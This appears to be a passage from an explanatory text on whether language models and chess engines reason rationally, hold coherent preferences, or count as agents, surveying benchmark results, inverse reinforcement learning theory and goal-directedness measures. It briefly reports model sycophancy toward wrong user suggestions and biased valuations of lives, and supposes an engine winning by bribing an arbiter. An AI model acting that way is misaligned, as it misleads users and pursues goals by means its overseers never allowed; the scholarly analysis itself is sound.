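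In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) compared seven models on 12 tasks, asking each question ten times. They defined rationality as reasoning by the rules of logic and probability, and recorded separately whether each response was correct and whether it resembled a human one. GPT-4 gave a correct answer with correct reasoning 69.2% of the time, and Claude 2 did so 55.0% of the time. The smallest Llama 2 model was wrong in 77.5% of its responses.

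Most of the wrong answers were unlike human ones. GPT-3.5 made the most human-like mistakes, in just 21.7% of its responses. In one response to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between doors, the small Llama 2 model wrote that a contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, but concluded that the choice didn't matter. The same model could also answer the same question correctly one time and illogically the next. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted this inconsistency as a further kind of irrationality.

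### Disguised puzzles in 2026

Language models in 2026 solve the classic puzzles almost perfectly. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 0.96 on 50 textbook probability problems, but 0.59 on 20 problems chosen to mislead intuition. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the misleading problems, at 0.84. When Avena and colleagues disguised famous paradoxes in new stories, scores fell by more than 20% on average.

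One disguised problem also reverses the answer. A contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep that a billionaire would pay a great deal to recover. The contestant wants the golden sheep, but the host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors, choosing at random among those that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one. The question is whether the contestant should switch to the remaining door.

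If the contestant first picked the golden sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant first picked the car, he would have revealed it only half the time. The chance that the first door hides the golden sheep is therefore

$$\frac{\frac13\times 1}{\frac13\times 1+\frac13\times\frac12}=\frac23,$$

and the contestant should stay. In the classic Monty Hall problem the contestant wants the car and should switch, and several models gave that answer here too. We can score their answer by four standards.

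| Standard | Verdict on "switch" | Further fact needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Perhaps a good prediction of text, but a failure if training rewarded correct answers | What the training rewarded |
| Logic and probability | Wrong, since switching wins only one time in three | None |
| Coherence | Undecided | The model's other answers |
| Likeness to human answers | Probably not the usual human mistake | How people answer this version |

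A model would contradict itself if it gave a ⅔ probability that the golden sheep was behind the first door and still advised switching. If it put that probability at ⅓, it would be wrong about the odds, but its advice would be sensible given that estimate. People who get the classic problem wrong usually think that both doors are equally good. Advising a switch here looks more like the mistake of somebody who remembers the famous solution and hasn't noticed that the prize is different.

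Avena and colleagues conclude that language models are "not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners". Their results support the narrower claim that a familiar story can lead a model to use the wrong method. They chose the 20 problems because the problems are misleading. They also acknowledge AI's progress in advanced mathematics, citing an OpenAI proof from May 2026 about distances between points in the plane.

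The study also tested sycophancy by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to each problem. A wrong answer alone lowered scores by 11%, one with a made-up justification by 7%, and one with a justification taken from another model's real mistake by 34%. Reasoning step by step helped most models with the misleading problems, but did not clearly protect them against wrong suggestions.

### Does longer reasoning remove bias?

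Many tests of bias have no single correct answer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management scenarios in two versions, which differed only in something that shouldn't affect the decision. In tests of *anchoring*, for instance, one version mentions an irrelevant number that tends to pull people's estimates towards it. The bias score is

$$s=k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

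where *μ*<sub>C</sub> and *μ*<sub>T</sub> are the average answers without and with the irrelevant feature, *n* is the number of points on the answer scale, and *k* is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If a high number raises the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2.

Kraishan tested six biases, and only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in people. Four others leaned the opposite way in every model, including the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or a loss, which was the only one whose reversal was statistically reliable. A model with a reversed bias is less like a person but no more rational, because its answer still depends on something irrelevant.

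Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. But although they could use up to 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used only about 620 on average and GPT-5.1 about 118, so the experiment can't show how reasoning for thousands of tokens would affect bias. Asking a model to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it. This is promising, but five scenarios are too few to be sure.

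### Do language models have coherent preferences?

A model could pass every probability test and still have preferences that conflict. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such conflicts in 23 models, using 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions with the order swapped, and then fitted a utility to each outcome:

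$$p_A=\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}$$

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the model picks outcome A over outcome B, *m* is an outcome's average utility, *v* is the variance of its utility, and Φ converts *d* into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities one unit apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the better one about 84% of the time. Preferences count as coherent to the extent that the fitted utilities predict choices not used in the fitting.

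The predictions improved as models became larger and more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

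GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with a four-point scale and again found that GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair.

The forced choices still carry some information despite the neutral answers, since a model with no preference should have shown no pattern when forced to choose. But a preference that disappears when the model can answer neutrally is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Khan and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

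In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test of coherence. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model that prefers protecting a forest to some other outcome should still prefer it if the protection becomes stronger. They had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, and checked whether a model ever chose a better version less often than a worse one.

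On average, only 59.5% of the sequences had no such reversal. Scores ranged from 10.1% for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet the models ranked the seven versions correctly 97.3% of the time when they compared the versions directly. The test is strict, because one changed answer out of 20 can create a reversal. Most sequences also rose overall. Still, the results don't fit the claim that coherence grows with scale. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered that of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

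Prices make inconsistencies easier to see. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another, it should also estimate that the traveller would be indifferent between them if the first cost $50 more. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. The answers disagreed so much that no single utility function could reproduce them. The questions were about a described customer's preferences, not the model's own, but the result matters to anyone who wants a model to shop for them.

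Even a model that ranks outcomes coherently may not work harder for the ones it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know the promised outcomes preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Texts written after an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models had room to improve.

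Many of the lower-ranked outcomes also involved saving lives, and a person might work as hard for those as for the higher-ranked ones. But the models did no worse when Zhou and Ackerman promised nothing. Their result counts against inferring a general goal from coherent choices, just as a chess engine that consistently chooses winning moves hasn't thereby shown that it would bribe an arbiter to win.

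### When the test is at fault

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. A nervous student can fail an exam on material she knows. Similarly, a chess engine that finds a checkmate will still lose the game if it sends the move in a notation the interface can't read.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer in the format a test requires, but shows the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. In Kraishan's experiment, the model Qwen3-Instruct sometimes gave a percentage when the question asked for an option number, and Kraishan excluded those answers instead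 of scoring them as biased. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's tests, the largest Llama 2 model gave no answer 41.7% of the time, and we can infer little about its grasp of probability from those missing answers.

A researcher can check for such problems by changing only the feature of the task that might be interfering. If the model then succeeds reliably, the earlier failure showed a limit of the test. If the model still fails across several formats and wordings, even with enough time to reason, it probably lacks the ability. Successes need checking too, because GPT-3's answers to famous puzzles looked much better before Binz and Schulz changed the wording.

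Comparisons with people can also be unfair. Human participants often get instructions and practice questions, while models get neither. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against excusing people's mistakes as performance errors while treating a model's mistakes as proof of incompetence. Most adults who say that the ball costs 10 cents can do the subtraction, and if a model can do it too, its mistake should be excused in the same way.

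The golden sheep problem is harder to classify. Models that score 0.96 on textbook problems know enough probability to solve it, so we could say that the familiar story interfered with their performance. But noticing that a familiar story has changed is part of reasoning well. Answering "switch" is a performance error if the test is meant to measure knowledge of probability, but it is evidence of a real weakness if the test is meant to measure whether a model can tell which problem it faces.

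## Can behaviour show both what a program wants and how well it reasons?

When a language model tells the contestant to switch away from the golden sheep, we call the advice a mistake because we assume that the model was trying to help. If it wanted the contestant to lose, the same advice would be good reasoning. We can't judge how well a system reasons without knowing what it wants, or infer what it wants from its behaviour without knowing how well it reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't settle both questions, even if we observe all of it.

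### Splitting a policy into a goal and a planner

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) try to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. They write the goal as a *reward function* *R*, which gives a number to each action in each state and does the job of a utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann add a *planner* *p*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, errors and biases, so a grandmaster and a beginner who both want to win have the same reward function but different planners. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy π if

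$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The observer in this set-up already knows the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The observer only has to split that policy into what the agent wants and how well it reasons.

Theorem 1 shows that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. So if any planner is allowed, the policy doesn't restrict the reward function. Stockfish's moves fit a desire to win, but also a desire to lose or to keep its bishops off the edge of the board.

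IRL researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward changes neither which behaviour is best nor what the agent prefers. Some others disappear if we can watch a rational agent in enough different environments. Watching more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward function it is given can do so in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

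### Three odd descriptions of a small program

Suppose a small program answers draw offers in a chess match. It has two states, *ahead* and *behind*, and two actions, *accept* and *decline*. It declines when it is ahead and accepts when it is behind. Most people would say that it wants as many points as possible and takes half a point when it is likely to lose. The table gives three other descriptions, which follow a general recipe from Armstrong and Mindermann, who call such descriptions *degenerate*.

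| Description | Reward: decline when ahead | Reward: accept when ahead | Reward: decline when behind | Reward: accept when behind | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Returns the program's actual policy, whatever the rewards |
| Perfectly rational about doing exactly what it does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational about the opposite | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |

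The indifferent planner declines a draw when ahead and accepts one when behind, regardless of the rewards. The rational planner makes the same choices because it picks the higher reward, and each of these choices has a reward of 1 while the alternative has 0. The anti-rational planner also makes them, because it picks the lower reward and each choice now has a reward of −1 instead of 1. No series of draw offers could show which description is right, or whether the program simply wants points.

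### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually reject contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would work here, measuring a description's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest program). Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes a very short instruction. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
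2. Another short instruction, such as "return this policy whatever the reward", turns the policy into a degenerate pair.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any compatible pair can be.

For the indifferent pair, written (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0), and any compatible pair (*p*, *R*), this gives

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c,$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on the programming language. As with universal intelligence, the choice of language matters. Somebody could design one in which the single character "0" stands for the description we want and every other description is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the short instructions really are short. Ordinary programming languages should qualify, since picking the highest reward takes little more than a loop. Choosing the contrived language would amount to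 writing in the answer by hand.

They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex wouldn't be enough either, since we could use one degenerate description for half of the states and another for the rest.

This shows only that the degenerate descriptions are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the description people would endorse is more complex. Unlike the degenerate descriptions, it has to include how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

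The weakness of this argument is that a sensible description can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. This is quite plausible for a chess engine, whose code contains a search and a way of scoring positions.

But simplicity still wouldn't settle the direction of the goal. If *p* and *R* fit a policy, so do −*p* and −*R*, where −*p* treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length. A programmer could reverse the sign of every score in Shannon's formula and swap "highest" and "lowest" throughout the search, and the program would play the same moves. So simplicity can't distinguish an engine that wants to win from one that wants to lose but always picks the worst move for that goal.

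### How badly a wrong guess can turn out

Suppose an assistant wants to act on behalf of an agent whose goal it has to guess. Its *regret* is the difference between the reward it could have earned for the agent and the reward it actually earns:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R$$

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for any policy π that the assistant follows:

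$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\ge\tfrac12\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

If nothing rules out any reward function, the assistant can't be sure of doing better than half as badly as the worst possible policy.

A single choice between two actions shows why the bound is half the largest possible regret. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that picks one action risks the full 2, because the agent may have wanted the other. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 when it could have been 1, so the regret is 1. No other way of choosing has a lower worst case. The bound doesn't measure how likely a bad guess is, which depends on what else we assume about the agent.

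### Two accounts of the same chess moves

The same problem arises when we ask what a chess engine wants. On a *board-only* account, its reward function depends only on what happens on the board, and its planner searches sensibly in the time available. On an *any-means* account, its reward function favours winning by any means, but its planner considers only legal chess moves.

Both accounts give the same move in every position, but they differ on what counts as a mistake. If the engine could have won by bribing the arbiter and didn't, that is a serious error on the any-means account but not an error at all on the board-only account.

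To choose between them, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about the goal or the planner that we can't deduce from observation. We might assume that a program can't want something it can't represent, which favours the board-only account. Or we might assume that a program wants whatever its designers built it to achieve, which could favour the any-means account if the designers cared only about results. The moves don't support either assumption over the other.

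An assumption like this can also enter unnoticed through the list of options. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward function can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. Someone who assumes that Stockfish is rational and could bribe the arbiter will conclude that it dislikes bribery, but they would conclude nothing about bribery if they left that option off the list.

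The choice matters if we want to help the engine get what it wants or correct its faults.

### What Alice wants

One way to separate what a program wants from how well it reasons is to look inside it. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. That gives her a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding.

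She may call because she wants the money and trusts the odds. Or she may want Bob, think a big win would flatter him, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

Suppose that Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call here, but the code gives us a reason to say that the first wants money and the second wants Bob.

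That reading depends on knowing what the variables mean. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge of an agent's outputs, white-box knowledge of its algorithm, and *structured* white-box knowledge, which includes what each part of the algorithm does or means. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* shows why structured knowledge is hard to get. If Alice thinks Bob tends to bluff, a variable that rises with his confidence could mean that she expects him to have a bad hand. We would have better reason to treat the variable as an estimate of his hand if it moved in the right direction whenever he revealed his cards.

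A chess engine that uses minimax raises a similar problem, because its code contains one part that favours White and another that favours Black. When the engine plays White, we take the first part to express its goal and the second to be its model of the opponent. We can easily settle which part is which by checking which part's choice the engine plays, but we still have to decide that this is the right check.

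Sometimes even a program's complete code doesn't show what its goal is. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a program that presses one button until somebody outside presses a switch, and then presses a second button. Pressing the switch again returns it to the first. Armstrong offers three readings. The program may like the first button, in which case the switch forces it to act against its wishes. It may like the second, in which case the switch frees it. Or the switch may change which button it likes.

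Stockfish has far more internal structure than this. Its code favours the board-only account if we assume that a program can't want what it doesn't represent.

To find out what a human Alice wants, we would normally look at the rest of her life, such as how she responds to Bob's flirting or what she tells her closest friends. *Figuring out what Alice wants* says this would work only because we already assume a lot about how people think. A non-human Alice could want Bob and still act in every situation exactly as a woman who wants money would.

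Armstrong nevertheless calls the problem of learning human values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People interpret one another in similar ways, and largely agree about who is angry or whether alcohol impairs judgement, so he hopes to extract their shared assumptions. A commenter objected that these assumptions are no easier to identify than the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed but thought neither task was insoluble.

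This approach is less promising for chess engines. People disagree about whether an engine wants to win, so there is less shared practice to extract.

### Assuming how the program reasons

We could instead fix the planner in advance. If we assume that an engine is bounded-optimal, we only have to find the reward functions for which no other program on its machine would do better. But new versions of Stockfish keep beating old ones on the same hardware, so the assumption is false for the old ones. It also makes complete indifference a possible answer again, because every program is optimal if all outcomes are worth 0. The corresponding assumption for people is that their biases make the best use of a limited brain in their ancestors' environment. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to apply, and point out that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

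It is easier to assume the goal and infer the limits on reasoning. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) assumed that human chess players all want to win and choose moves by a particular kind of tree search. They then estimated how much each group of players searched. The estimates rose with the players' ratings, their opponents' ratings and the time available. The model predicted about 44.2% of moves correctly, compared with 42.1% for a network that imitated people without searching. The results are sensible but depend on the assumed goal, since a strong player who lost on purpose would probably look like one who had hardly searched.

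Most IRL research assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, under which an agent chooses better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better actions. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that we can infer only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from an agent's choices. If a player picks one of two moves 73% of the time, β could be 1 with a difference in value of 1, or 10 with a difference of 0.1. So we can't tell from the choices whether the player cares a lot about the outcome but chooses unreliably, or cares little and chooses reliably.

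The assumption may also be wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that methods which assume perfectly optimal behaviour tolerate no error in that assumption, while methods which assume Boltzmann rationality tolerate many kinds. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a method that wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best actions if the agent takes those actions most often. An engine that always misses a certain kind of checkmate fails this condition, and we would wrongly infer that it prefers not to give checkmate.

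Mistakes about what the agent expects are more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that standard models, including Boltzmann rationality, tolerate no error in how much the agent values the future or in how the environment responds to its actions. For example, Leela makes objectively worse moves to set traps for people, so an observer who assumed that its opponents always find the best reply might conclude that Leela prefers bad positions.

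*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case of an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal. If a reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, the learned reward function carries over to new environments about as well as the expert does. But this guarantee excludes experts that never vary their choices, such as an engine that always plays the same move in the same position.

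*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are still learning. If we know only that an agent's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, we can eventually learn which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. For a program learning which chess opening to play, we could find its best opening but not how it values the rest. If the program's choices instead approach Boltzmann rationality with a known β, we can also learn the openings' relative values from how often it plays each one.

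Developers who train language models on human ratings face the same problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat all departures from the raters' true preferences as uniform noise, although some are systematic biases. It proposes adjusting β so that less reliable comparisons count for less. Deciding which comparisons are less reliable again requires a normative assumption.

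### Labelled examples and new environments

Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. Its training examples pair behaviour with the correct rewards. The network did nearly as well as possible on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour, and it also inferred goals from very poor demonstrations in simulated robotics tasks.

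The method needs labels that are already trusted, and the new behaviour has to come from the same kind of agent as the examples. We could train chess engines to win, to lose or to capture queens, and teach a network to tell them apart by their moves. But we couldn't use the network to find out whether an engine wants to win by any means, because we couldn't label any engine that way without first settling the dispute.

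Giving a program more options, or watching it in a new environment, provides evidence that ordinary games can't. But it may take many such tests, because even a perfectly rational agent with a known goal can be unpredictable in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment A succeeds 40% of the time and treatment B 60%, and the AI knows this. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of how the treatments work fit the training data exactly, but make opposite predictions for these patients:

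| Model the AI may have learned | Success of A with the drug | Success of B with the drug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

The AI's past choices don't reveal which model it has learned. Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which we can rule out a choice in advance. This condition is easier to meet if the new situation was common in training.

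If Stockfish could bribe the arbiter and never did, most people would take that as evidence that winning by any means isn't its goal. By Theorem 1, its behaviour would also fit that goal combined with a planner that overlooks bribes. If Stockfish passed up enough different opportunities to cheat, hardly anyone would believe this second explanation, but rejecting it would still require the normative assumption that agents don't usually overlook every chance to get what they want.

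## Can agency be measured, and does the answer depend on the observer?

By Armstrong and Mindermann's result, a program's behaviour also fits a description in which it has no goal and simply does what it does, so behaviour alone can't show that a program has a goal, let alone which one. Researchers have nevertheless devised tests to detect agents or measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. Each test assumes something about how an agent would choose, and changing that assumption can change the result for a chess engine.

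### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of describing the same system. A *device* follows a rule that maps its inputs directly to its outputs, while an *agent* picks its outputs to maximise a utility function. This turns Dennett's physical and intentional stances into something an observer can calculate with. The observer starts by treating the two descriptions as equally likely, records a *trajectory* of inputs and outputs, and applies Bayes' rule:

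$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{trajectory})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability that an agent would have produced the recorded outputs, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. *M*<sub>d</sub> is the corresponding probability for a device, averaged over all the rules the observer considers. If agents would produce a trajectory one time in 1,000 and devices one time in 9,000, the probability that an agent produced it is 0.9.

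To calculate *M*<sub>g</sub>, the observer has to know what an agent with a given goal would do. Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent is only approximately rational. At each step it takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They give equal weight to values of ε from 0 to 1, so the possible agents include some that often miss the best action.

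Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a yellow triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each possible device was a rule that determined the next move only from what was in the cell ahead and which way the triangle had last moved. That still allows 4<sup>24</sup> rules, or about 280 trillion. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

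| What the triangle did | Likelier description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

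The wandering route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a device would seldom have got there by accident.

The random triangle shows a weakness of the method. Both descriptions predicted its moves slightly worse than blind guessing would have, but the formula must still divide all the probability between them. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall also came out as a device. One could say it wanted to avoid walls, but that goal was not among the four on the observer's list.

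Whether the triangle that changed direction is judged to be an agent or a device depends heavily on what the observer allows an agent to do. The odds in the table are for agents that occasionally switch goals. If an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, the odds favor the device description by about a trillion to one.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. A wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are easier to use. A thermostat is borderline, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can be described more briefly as wanting to win at Go than by its mechanism, which takes a huge list of numbers to specify, even though the network can play strong Go by just reacting to the position,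 without any search.

By the same reasoning, Stockfish looks like an agent, but that could change as the record of its games grows. Suppose that "it plays to win" leaves three candidate moves each turn, as Dennett's estimate implies, so that specifying each move takes another 1.6 bits. A complete listing of the program might take 10 million bits (an invented figure), but with fixed settings it would predict every move exactly. After about 6.3 million moves, or 160,000 games, the listing would become the shorter description, and Stockfish would count as a device. The observer could keep the agent description competitive by adding details of how the engine searches, but with enough details that description would contain the program.

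### Would it act differently in a different world?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a method which considers only what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe, because it would stop the water as well as a plug. They add that such a method struggles when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no description of the choice can be shorter than the choice itself.

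"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm fits this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent in this sense.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares:

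1. The mouse chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time.
2. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left gets it with probability 0.30.
3. The experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. An agent switches to the left.
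4. To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenter makes its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
5. Finally, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to everything that follows. If the mouse keeps adjusting its choice even then, it was not doing so for the sake of the consequences.

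An installed thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They also count the training of a game-playing program as an agent, but generally not the finished program, whose policy no longer changes.

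In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turned the definition into a scale. To have agency, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A language model adapts only to its context, a robotic gripper can adjust its own parameters after a failed grasp, and a person can rethink a whole strategy. Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat because it can't adapt at all, and they don't credit it with its designers' work.

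Stockfish would be in the same position as the thermostat if the rules of chess changed. Stalemate, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, is currently a draw. If it became a win for the player who forces it, installed copies of Stockfish would still avoid stalemate when ahead, but the developers would soon release a version adapted to the new rule. By this test, Stockfish is an agent only if its developers are counted as part of the system.

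But Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually adapt if *suitably informed*, and it is unclear what informing a chess engine would involve. If a programmer changed the value of stalemate in the code, the existing search would at once start steering towards stalemate. We could describe this as telling the engine about the new rule or as building a new engine. Whether Stockfish by itself counts as an agent depends on which description is right, and the definition doesn't settle that.

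### How well does a goal predict the moves?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The observer first picks a utility function. For every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, the observer then works out the most random behaviour that would achieve that level. For a single choice this gives the Boltzmann formula. The observer uses whichever reliability β predicts the system best, and compares the result with random guessing. For one choice among *n* actions,

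$$\mathrm{MEG}=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a)-\ln\tfrac1n\right],$$

where π<sub>β</sub>(*a*) is the probability that the model gave to the action the system took.

In another example with a mouse, it can see which side the cheese is on and goes there 80% of the time. The best model also gives that side a probability of 0.8, so the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln\tfrac12\approx 0.19.$$

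A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses by coin toss scores 0. The scores add up over several choices, so a long task can give much stronger evidence of a goal than a short one.

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score, and a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. But a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because we can predict its behaviour perfectly by assuming it does the opposite of what the goal requires. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems negative scores. Without that change, an engine that always finds the only losing move can look as directed at winning as one that always finds the only winning move.

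The measure was tested on a small grid where a program had to reach a goal square, avoid a cliff and cope with wind. The score fell towards zero as the program made more random moves. It also fell as the task became easier. Measured against the task's own reward, the best policy scored 37.8 with one goal square but only 16.8 with three, because more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a program is pursuing the goal. When the test instead used whichever utility function best fitted the program's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The program was still heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the task's own reward described its behaviour better.

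According to one of their theorems, a system that can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. A chess engine can affect the prize money only through what happens on the board, so some goal about the board predicts its moves at least as well as the goal of winning prize money does. The theorem would no longer apply if the engine could also affect the prize money in another way, such as by emailing the organiser.

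### How a change of standard changes the verdict

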